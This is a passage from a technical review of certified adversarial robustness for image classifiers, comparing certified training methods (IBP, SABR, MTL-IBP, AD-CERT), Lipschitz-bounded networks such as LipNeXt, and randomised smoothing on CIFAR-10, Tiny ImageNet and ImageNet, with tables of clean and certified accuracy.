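In the *CTBENCH* results for CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP, which combines an attack loss with the IBP loss, had the highest certified accuracy at both perturbation radii.

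| Seven-layer network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean accuracy | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| PGD training, clean accuracy | 88.7% | 78.7% |
| PGD training, accuracy under attack | 72.4% | 35.9% |
| MTL-IBP, clean accuracy | 78.8% | 54.3% |
| MTL-IBP, accuracy under attack | 67.7% | 36.0% |
| MTL-IBP, certified accuracy | 64.4% | 35.4% |

A perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy of the already trained MTL-IBP networks by at most 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.6 points at 8/255, because attacks succeeded on the rest of the uncertified images. It would not change clean accuracy.

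Better bounds during training could recover more of the lost clean accuracy. MTL-IBP had 10 points less clean accuracy than PGD training at 2/255 and 24 points less at 8/255, although at the larger radius both networks were about equally accurate under attack. How much of this difference is recoverable depends on whether the PGD network is actually robust, and the verifier in *CTBENCH* ran out of time before determining that.

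The other 3 and 13 points of clean accuracy are lost in going from ordinary to PGD training. PGD training has no verified bound in its loss, so there is no reason to expect tighter bounds alone to recover them. More data or a better model might recover some of them, unless the distribution of images itself makes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable.

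## The measured trade-off on image benchmarks

The accuracy lost to certified training rises steeply with the attack radius. Most published comparisons use ℓ∞ balls of radius 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. They also use the same network, CNN7, which has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 17 million weights for CIFAR-10 images. Every network in the table is a CNN7. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy over the stated ball, in per cent.

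| Training method | Source | Verifier | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mao and colleagues | – | 91.3 / – | 91.3 / – | 48.0 / – |
| PGD | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 88.7 / undecided | 78.7 / undecided | 46.8 / undecided |
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
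| SABR | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| STAPS | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 77.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.1 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | Branch and bound | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | αβ-CROWN | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

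AD-CERT, which learns from an adversarially trained teacher, has the highest certified accuracy in every column. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 12 points lower than that of ordinary training at 2/255 and 38 points lower at 8/255. Its error on clean images is 21% at the smaller radius and 46% at the larger one, compared with 9% for ordinary training. On Tiny ImageNet, its clean accuracy is 8 points lower.

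The PGD entries are undecided because the verifier ran out of time. Under attack, the PGD networks were still correct on 72.4%, 35.9% and 33.2% of the images in the three settings.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 can exceed 35 to 36%. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, an architecture without ReLUs whose outputs cannot change faster than its inputs, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy in this setting, with 54.8% clean accuracy. It does much worse than AD-CERT in the other two settings, with certified accuracies of 56.9% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

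### Records for accuracy under attack

The best adversarially trained networks score far higher at 8/255. RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10 and a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues as fifth. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.7% robust accuracy for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues, so the record is at least that high.

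This is about twice the certified accuracy of AD-CERT, but the comparison is unequal. The two ranked networks are WideResNets with about 370 million and 270 million weights, roughly 20 and 15 times as many as CNN7. Networks near the top of the ranking also usually train on many more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, most of them synthetic. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, 500,000 extra images alone added almost 7 points.

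Smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone score much lower. Pan's 18-layer network reached 50.5% under AutoAttack. On CNN7, PGD training reached 35.9%, and EDAC, a more recent form of adversarial training, reached 42.5%. AD-CERT can therefore prove robustness on about as many images as a PGD-trained network of the same size classifies correctly under attack, but its clean accuracy is 25 points lower.

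Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which rankings by robust accuracy can hide. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds a substantial loss. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in that comparison have clean accuracies between 82% and 94%.

### Retuning the older methods

Published certified accuracies differ partly because of tuning, code and verifiers. In *CTBENCH* (ICML 2025), Mao and colleagues gave every certified method the same network, verifier, weight initialization scheme and form of training schedule. They then tuned each method's settings and strengthened the penalty on large weights until training and validation results roughly matched.

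They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. When a batch was too large for memory, that code split it and normalised each part using only that part's statistics. Some of it also used different statistics for the attack and the clean loss, so the two were computed on slightly different networks.

The older methods improved in certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from 52.9% to 56.0%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy rose from 54.0% to 57.1%, but its clean accuracy fell by 4 points, so some of the gain may reflect a different trade-off between the two. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP improved on both measures, with certified accuracy rising from 17.9% to 22.1%.

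The next table shows how this changed MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy, measured in percentage points. MTL-IBP is one of the strongest recent methods.

| Benchmark | Lead in earlier publications | Lead in *CTBENCH* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the claimed advantage of recent methods "drops significantly" under fair conditions. This is true at the larger radii, where the lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 13 of 10,000 images, but most of the advantage remains at the smaller radii.

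Mao and colleagues sampled points around MNIST images and counted the ReLUs that switched on or off between them. Adversarial training reduced this number, and certified training reduced it further. At a radius of 0.1, an IBP network had about a third as many switching units as an EDAC network. With fewer switching units, a verifier has fewer cases to check, and the loss is smoother, which makes it easier for an attack to maximize. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only 0.1% of the images were neither successfully attacked nor verified as robust.

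Different certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues took six networks, each trained with a different certified method, and counted how many could be certified on each of 10,000 MNIST test images. At a radius of 0.3, no network could be certified on 452 of the images, and all six could be certified on 9,180. If the networks failed independently, the expected counts would be almost zero and 6,816. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically difficult. They found the same pattern with other architectures, verification methods and datasets, but all six training methods rely on interval bounds, which could be another reason for the shared failures.

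Certified training also affected accuracy on corrupted digits, which none of the networks had seen in training. It raised accuracy for many of the 15 kinds of corruption and lowered it for others, such as changes in brightness. A method's rank in certified accuracy was a poor predictor of its rank on corrupted images.

### Fronts instead of single results

*CTBENCH* tuned each method for certified accuracy, which can sacrifice clean accuracy that a user would want to keep. Kaulen and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead looked for each method's whole Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other.

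They searched over all the main settings at once, including the learning rate, warm-up length, training radius and loss weights. After each trial, they used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the settings expected to extend the front most. Each method had 300 trials per benchmark, 100 from each of three random seeds. The search ignored results below a minimum clean or certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, the minimums were 60% clean and 40% certified.

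Complete verification of every trial would have taken too long, so the search used certified accuracy from fast bounds. The complete verifier αβ-CROWN then checked only the networks on the resulting front, or a selection of them if many were nearly identical, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The table gives clean / certified accuracy at the two ends of each front and at one point in the middle. The exception is MTL-IBP's front on Tiny ImageNet, which has only two points.

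| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.3 / 54.3; 71.4 / 55.5; 69.2 / 56.0 | 62.2 / 28.3; 56.9 / 32.8; 51.0 / 35.4 | 34.2 / 20.8; 32.1 / 21.6; 31.9 / 21.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.5 / 54.1; 77.7 / 57.1; 76.3 / 60.9 | 61.4 / 28.7; 55.1 / 33.8; 49.7 / 34.8 | 32.4 / 20.7; 31.2 / 21.0; 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 83.1 / 60.0; 82.0 / 64.1; 79.9 / 64.5 | 59.1 / 28.7; 58.1 / 31.6; 54.9 / 35.0 | 42.3 / 23.1; 42.1 / 27.4; 40.6 / 28.9 |
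| MTL-IBP | 81.5 / 62.8; 79.9 / 64.5; 79.1 / 64.6 | 58.8 / 32.6; 55.0 / 34.7; 51.9 / 35.7 | 39.8 / 30.5; 39.8 / 30.7 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP form the joint front of all four methods. SABR is better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy by a tenth of a point. CROWN-IBP, which dates from 2019, improved most. Kaulen and colleagues report that its clean accuracy rose by nearly 6 points over the best earlier results. In their comparison with the original publication, one network gains 5.3 points of clean accuracy and 5.9 points of certified accuracy. The gain over *CTBENCH* is larger, with clean accuracy rising from 67.6% to 77.7% at the same certified accuracy of 57.1%.

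Much of this gain comes from continuing to train on a mix of the verified loss and the loss on clean images after the radius has reached its target. The original IBP and CROWN-IBP did this, but *CTBENCH* and other recent studies used the verified loss alone from that point. In all three CROWN-IBP networks in the table for 2/255, the clean loss had more than half of the weight until the end of training.

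At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely risen since 2021, when an improved version of IBP reached 35.0%, less than a point below AD-CERT's result in 2026. Clean accuracy rose more over the same period, from 48.9% to 53.7%. The four methods' highest certified accuracies are within a point of each other, and only the two oldest methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, reached clean accuracies above 60%.

The search may have missed some good networks at this radius. It capped SABR's parameter for the size of its small box and MTL-IBP's weight on the verified loss at 0.5, and the best certified networks of both methods were at or close to that limit. SABR's front also stays slightly below the 35.3% certified accuracy that the method reached in *CTBENCH*.

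On Tiny ImageNet, tuning mattered more than most new methods. SABR's original publication reported 28.9% clean and 20.5% certified accuracy. With new settings, the same method reached 40.6% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy, better than AD-CERT on both measures. MTL-IBP reached 30.7% certified accuracy, only 2.5 points below the PGD-trained CNN7's accuracy under attack. MTL-IBP's weight on the verified loss was 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed, and it trained on a radius 1.3 times the target.

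With the settings from earlier publications, Kaulen and colleagues' software gave results close to the published ones, so the gains do not come from different code. Small differences between points on the fronts are unreliable, however, because each trial trained only one network. When they repeated the training with three seeds, the standard deviation of the accuracies was up to half a point, and some points on a front turned out to be worse than others on both measures. MTL-IBP's lead of a tenth of a point over SABR at 2/255 is well within this variation.

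### Choosing settings on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field. They call this practice "clearly problematic" and measured its effect by repeating the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images as a validation set. The fronts from the validation set were worse than those from the test set for every method at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. Published results have therefore overstated how well these methods work on new images.

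One reason is that the best of many test scores is partly due to luck. With 10,000 test images and a true certified accuracy of 64%, random sampling of the images gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. If 20 networks were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.9 points better than it is. The real effect is probably smaller because certified networks tend to fail on the same images. If the final networks in the validation experiment also trained without the held-out images, part of the gap comes from having less training data.

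The certificates on the test images remain valid. But the first section's lower limit on robustness for new inputs does not apply to these results, because it requires that the test images were not used for tuning.

Tuning on the test set also makes comparisons between papers less fair, because a method tuned over more trials has more chances of a lucky score. This effect is too small to explain differences of several points, such as the gap between IBP and MTL-IBP at 2/255.

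### Distillation under equal conditions

Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the state of the art for ReLU networks, but they compared it with the *CTBENCH* results, not the later fronts. On Tiny ImageNet, the retuned SABR and MTL-IBP now have higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT keeps a small lead, with 65.1% against MTL-IBP's 64.6% at 2/255 and 35.8% against 35.7% at 8/255. A front for AD-CERT from the same number of trials would show whether it is better.

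Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT, which distils the teacher's probabilities, with CC-Dist, which distils the teacher's features. They used the same teacher, software and verifier for both.

| Benchmark | AD-CERT, clean / certified | CC-Dist, clean / certified | AD-CERT's gain in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2 / 65.2 | 81.0 / 59.8 | 5.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.5 / 35.6 | 54.3 / 34.6 | 1.1 points |
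| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.4 / 27.7 | 43.8 / 23.6 | 4.1 points |

The gain of up to 5.4 points probably overstates the benefit of distilling probabilities. The comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT for both methods, and De Palma's own version of CC-Dist reaches 64.6% certified accuracy at 2/255, nearly 5 points more than in this comparison. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning or a different teacher could narrow the gap. The two methods' published results differ by only half a point in certified accuracy, and CC-Dist has over 2 points more clean accuracy.

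CC-Dist also has the highest clean accuracy of any certified method here on Tiny ImageNet, at 43.8%, only 4 points below ordinary training. It has certificates for 27.9% of the images.

### A separate radius for each image

Users who need a minimum clean accuracy can compare methods at that level. At about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP both certify 64.5% of the images, while CROWN-IBP certifies 54.1%. None of the four fronts has a point at 85% clean accuracy.

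In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2024) try to preserve clean accuracy by adapting the training radius to each image. Their method finds the largest radius, up to a fixed maximum, at which IBP can currently certify the image, and computes the robust loss at that radius. A simple one-dimensional search is enough to find it because IBP's bounds loosen steadily as the radius grows.

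For example, suppose the maximum radius is 8/255, or about 0.031, and IBP's lower bound on one image's margin is 1 − 20r at radius r. The bound is still 0.37 at the maximum radius, so training uses that radius. If another image's bound is 0.5 − 50r, it reaches zero at r = 0.01, so training uses 0.01 for that image. At the maximum radius, its bound would be −1.07 and its loss 1.36. At 0.01, its loss is 0.69, so this difficult image has less influence on the weights.

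Nurlanov and colleagues report better trade-off curves than earlier certified training on several image datasets. However, they made this comparison before retuning raised the older methods' clean accuracy, in some cases by 10 points or more. The approach also suits some measures better than others. An image with a certified radius of 0.01 raises the average certified radius but does not count toward certified accuracy at 8/255.

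### What certified accuracy leaves open

High certified accuracy alone would not make a system secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security".

Cullen and colleagues' central objection concerns deployed systems, where nobody supplies the true label. A certified prediction can then be wrong, and even an adversarial example can be certified. As an extreme case, they describe a classifier that makes the same prediction for every input and can therefore certify all of them.

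Certified accuracy on a benchmark does not have this weakness, because it counts only correct predictions. The constant classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

Defenders of certificates can also answer the point about adversarial examples. If an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the altered input has a certificate of radius ε, the original input lies inside the certified ball, so both get the same prediction. For instance, suppose a classifier's boundary is at 0 on a line, and an attacker who can move an input by at most 0.5 moves one from 0.3 to −0.2. This changes the prediction, but the altered input is only 0.2 from the boundary, so it cannot get a certificate of radius 0.5. To get one, the attacker would have to move the input at least to −0.5, a distance of 0.8. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant against an attacker limited in this way, but point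 out that the constant prediction may still be wrong.

A system could therefore act only on certified predictions and refer all other inputs to a person. No attacker within the radius could then make it act wrongly on an input it would otherwise classify correctly. With AD-CERT's accuracy at 2/255, it would act wrongly on at most 21% of the test images, its error rate without an attack. The attacker could still force more referrals by altering inputs so that certification fails. Verification time is another obstacle, since complete verification of the MTL-IBP networks at this radius took an average of 47 seconds per image in a study by Kaulen and colleagues. They recommend that future work aim for networks that fast methods can verify.

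Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing them where no adversarial examples exist, and recommend giving only trusted users access to the certificates. Keeping certificates secret does little against an attacker who has the network's weights and can compute the same bounds. If a certificate covers all the changes an attacker can make, the attacker has no adversarial example to find.

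Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to lead users to neglect other security measures. They support this prediction by analogy with privacy guarantees rather than with data on users of certified models. Clearer descriptions of what a certificate covers would address this concern without changing the mathematics.

Their objection to the perturbation sets is harder to answer, because an attacker needs only one kind of change that the certificate does not cover. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 2/255 does not cover a change of three steps in a single colour value. It also does not generally cover a small rotation or shift of the image, which can change many values by far more than two steps.

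## Certificates from Lipschitz bounds and random noise

The ℓ∞ certificates in the previous sections use bounds on a network's hidden units, and the strongest verifiers can take minutes per image. Two other methods certify ℓ2 balls without such a verifier. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer. Each method has a setting that increases the certified radii but lowers clean accuracy.

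### The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

Suppose a binary classifier predicts the sign of a score f(x), and the Lipschitz constant of f is at most K. Moving the input a distance r then changes the score by at most Kr. The score cannot change sign while r is below |f(x)|/K, so |f(x)|/K is a certified radius.

With more classes, the same argument applies to the gap between the highest score and each of the others. If the whole vector of scores has Lipschitz constant K, the difference between any two scores has a constant of at most √2·K, and the certified radius is

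$$\frac{f_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,K}$$

where y is the predicted class. With K = 1 and top scores of 1.2 and 0.5, the radius is 0.7/√2, or 0.49. As Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on ten years of these networks, such a certificate costs a single pass through the network.

A good K is hard to find. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard. The product of the layers' constants is a valid bound, but it can be very loose. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together leave the values unchanged. Their true constant is 1, but the product is 2·2 = 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound exceeds a million, although the true constant is still 1.

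Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect their inputs without changing the distances between them. Each orthogonal matrix, and any product of them, therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Networks that combine orthogonal layers with activation functions that never increase distances, such as the absolute value, are called 1-Lipschitz networks.

### Why the constraint need not cost accuracy

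*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that limiting the slope of a network does not limit what it can learn in classification. If an ordinary network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. The certified radii also stay the same, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant are both divided by L.

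They also prove that, under a mild condition, every two-class classifier makes the same decisions as some 1-Lipschitz function, such as the signed distance to its decision boundary. This function gives exact certificates, since the absolute value of its score is the distance an attacker must move the input to change the decision. Nobody can write it down for the most accurate classifier, because that classifier's boundary is unknown. But 1-Lipschitz networks are also flexible in practice. Béthune and colleagues trained one to 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

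The choice of loss does affect accuracy. With labels y = ±1, the logistic loss with temperature τ is

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-\tau\,y f(x)}\big)$$

An ordinary network can make up for a small τ by increasing its weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. When τ is small, the loss is close to ln 2 − τyf(x)/2, so training maximises the average of yf(x), even if it misclassifies some examples. When τ is large, misclassified examples account for most of the loss.

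Four points on a line show the effect. The points 0 and 2 have label +1, and 1 and 3 have label −1. Each outer point makes up 40% of the data, and each inner point 10%. The table gives the 1-Lipschitz scores that minimise the loss.

| Temperature | Scores at 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Clean accuracy | Certified radius of correct points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 80% | 1.5 |
| τ = 5 | 0.65, −0.35, 0.35, −0.65 | 100% | 0.65 (outer), 0.35 (inner) |

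At τ = 1, the best function falls steadily from left to right, which misclassifies the inner points but gives the outer ones a larger certified radius. Raising τ to 5 classifies the inner points correctly but more than halves the radius of the outer ones, so certified accuracy at radius 1 drops from 80% to zero.

Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks to the default loss temperature of τ = 1. Their small convolutional network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a well-chosen temperature or margin in the loss.

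### Lipschitz networks with billions of weights

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained much larger 1-Lipschitz networks than before. At every training step, LipNeXt multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, whereas earlier methods recomputed the matrix from unconstrained weights. It approximates the rotation with a few matrix products and corrects the accumulated rounding errors once per epoch. It also shifts some features by one position to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

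The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, along with those of AOL, an earlier method by Prach and Lampert. The last three columns give certified accuracy at the stated ℓ2 radius. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

| Network | Weights | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
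| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, quadrupling the number of weights raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting. Adding synthetic images raised certified accuracy at the largest radius by almost 12 points. Doubling the network again improved clean accuracy far more than certified accuracy at that radius.

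On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network of 2 billion weights for each of two radii, without synthetic images. The network for radius 36/255 has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. The network for radius 1 has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. At radius 36/255, the advantage over earlier work is smaller when the earlier network also uses synthetic images. BRONet, a network by Lai and colleagues with only 86 million weights, certified 37.6% without them and 40.7% with them.

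### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing puts no constraint on the network. Take any base classifier f, and let ξ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input value. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big),\qquad \xi\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if the top class has a probability of at least p, with p above ½, then g keeps its prediction under every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

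$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof looks for the base classifier that an attacker would like best. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The top class covers a region that contains a share p of the original cloud, and the attacker wants this region to contain as little as possible of the moved one. How much more likely a point is in the moved cloud than in the original depends only on its position along δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and its share of the moved cloud is

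$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the top class's probability to 0.61 at worst, so the class still wins the vote.

Random perturbations alone, as in the section on robust optimisation, limit only how often a classifier fails. Smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee because it makes the noise part of the classifier. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f may still be easy to attack.

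The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate. Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability is a function of the input with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Dividing the function's value at x by this bound gives R.

### Confidence from a finite number of samples

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
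2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit for p that is too high with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the limit is above ½, insert it into the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the class that won the first vote may have won partly by luck.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.897, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. Sampling reduces the radius much more when nearly all copies agree. If the true probability were p, all n copies would agree with probability pⁿ, so when they do all agree, the lower limit with failure probability β is β^(1/n). For β = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this limit is 0.99993, and the largest possible radius is 3.81σ, or 1.91 for σ = 0.5, even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere. Ten times as many samples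 would raise the maximum only to 2.17.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 test images would yield at most ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for this makes a negligible difference to certified accuracy.

In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies of each ImageNet image and σ = 0.25, prediction took 0.15 seconds per image, was correct on 65% of the images and abstained on 12%. An attacker could cause more abstentions, even within the certified radius, by lowering the top class's probability to just above ½.

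### More noise, larger radius, lower accuracy

For a given p, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise hides more of the image, which lowers p and makes g wrong more often. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate base classifier on noisy images for each σ, and the table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.25 | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 | Certified, radius 1.5 |
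|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros follow from the sampling limit of 3.81σ, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 had 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at radius 1. In 2026, LipNeXt reached only 22.4% certified accuracy at the same radius with a far larger network. The smoothing figures come from only 500 test images, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. It is consistent with what Cullen and colleagues observed, that Lipschitz methods are faster than smoothing but often certify smaller radii. However, LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty and do not need 100,000 passes through a network.

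Later smoothing methods use a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy, then label the result with a classifier trained on clean images. The theorem still applies because it assumes nothing about f, so f can be the diffusion model and classifier together. These methods can therefore use the best available classifiers without retraining them.

Denoising does not fully restore the information lost to noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, but even the variant with the highest clean accuracy scored between 48% and 70%, depending on the setting. Taking a vote among five denoised versions, rather than using one, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further.

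The denoiser also introduces errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that diffusion models misestimate the noise, so the denoised images differ systematically from those the classifier saw in training. Training the classifier to tolerate these errors significantly improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

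Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, respond to the trade-off by combining two finished classifiers. One is accurate but not robust, and the other is robust but less accurate. For each class, the mixed classifier computes

(1 − α) · standard probability + α · robust probability

and predicts the class with the highest result.

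The theorem requires α to be at least ½. If the robust classifier's top class leads every other class by at least (1 − α)/α throughout a ball, the mixed classifier predicts that class throughout the ball. At worst, the standard classifier gives another class a probability of 1, which adds 1 − α in that class's favour. The robust classifier's lead adds at least α · (1 − α)/α = 1 − α in favour of its top class, which offsets this. The required lead is 0.25 for α = 0.8 and 1 for α = ½, where the robust classifier must be completely certain.

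The mixture can raise clean accuracy because robust classifiers tend to have low confidence when they are wrong. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard classifier's average lead was 0.98 on clean images it got right, while the robust classifier's was 0.43 on clean images it got wrong. If the two classifiers favor different classes with leads of this size and α = 0.6, the standard classifier's weighted lead (0.4 · 0.98 = 0.39) exceeds the robust classifier's (0.6 · 0.43 = 0.26), so the mixture predicts the standard classifier's class. On images that the robust classifier still got right under AutoAttack, its average lead was 0.77, above the 0.67 required when α = 0.6.

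This reduces the certified radius. If the robust classifier uses smoothing, and all the probability outside the top class could belong to one other class, Bai and colleagues' formula for the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(αp). For σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and α = 0.8, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.29. With the same σ and α, it cannot exceed 0.42, even as p approaches 1.

This limit helps explain their mixed results. Bai and colleagues mixed a 98.5% accurate standard classifier with a heavily smoothed one, and compared the mixture with a less heavily smoothed classifier of equal clean accuracy. When both were certified with a general Lipschitz bound, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. With the tighter bound specific to smoothing, the less heavily smoothed classifier certified more images, so the mixture's gain depended on using the weaker bound.

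The certificate also does not cover images that the robust classifier gets wrong and the standard classifier corrects, because it guarantees only that the mixture agrees with the robust classifier. If the robust classifier is Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.5, mixing could raise clean accuracy above 66%, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 could not rise above 43%. The additional correct predictions would have no guarantee against even a tiny perturbation.

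Bai and colleagues' best-known result is not certified. Their system reached 85.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 38.7% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using a third network to choose α for each input. A certificate for such a system would need a fixed minimum for α. They also prove that some choice of α for each input would make the mixture correct whenever either classifier is, but the choice in their proof depends on the true label.

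### Comparing ℓ2 with ℓ∞ certificates

A certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is not directly comparable with one of 65.1% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, because the radii are measured in different norms. As with the two balls compared in the first section, neither ball contains the other, so neither result implies a certified accuracy at the other's full radius.

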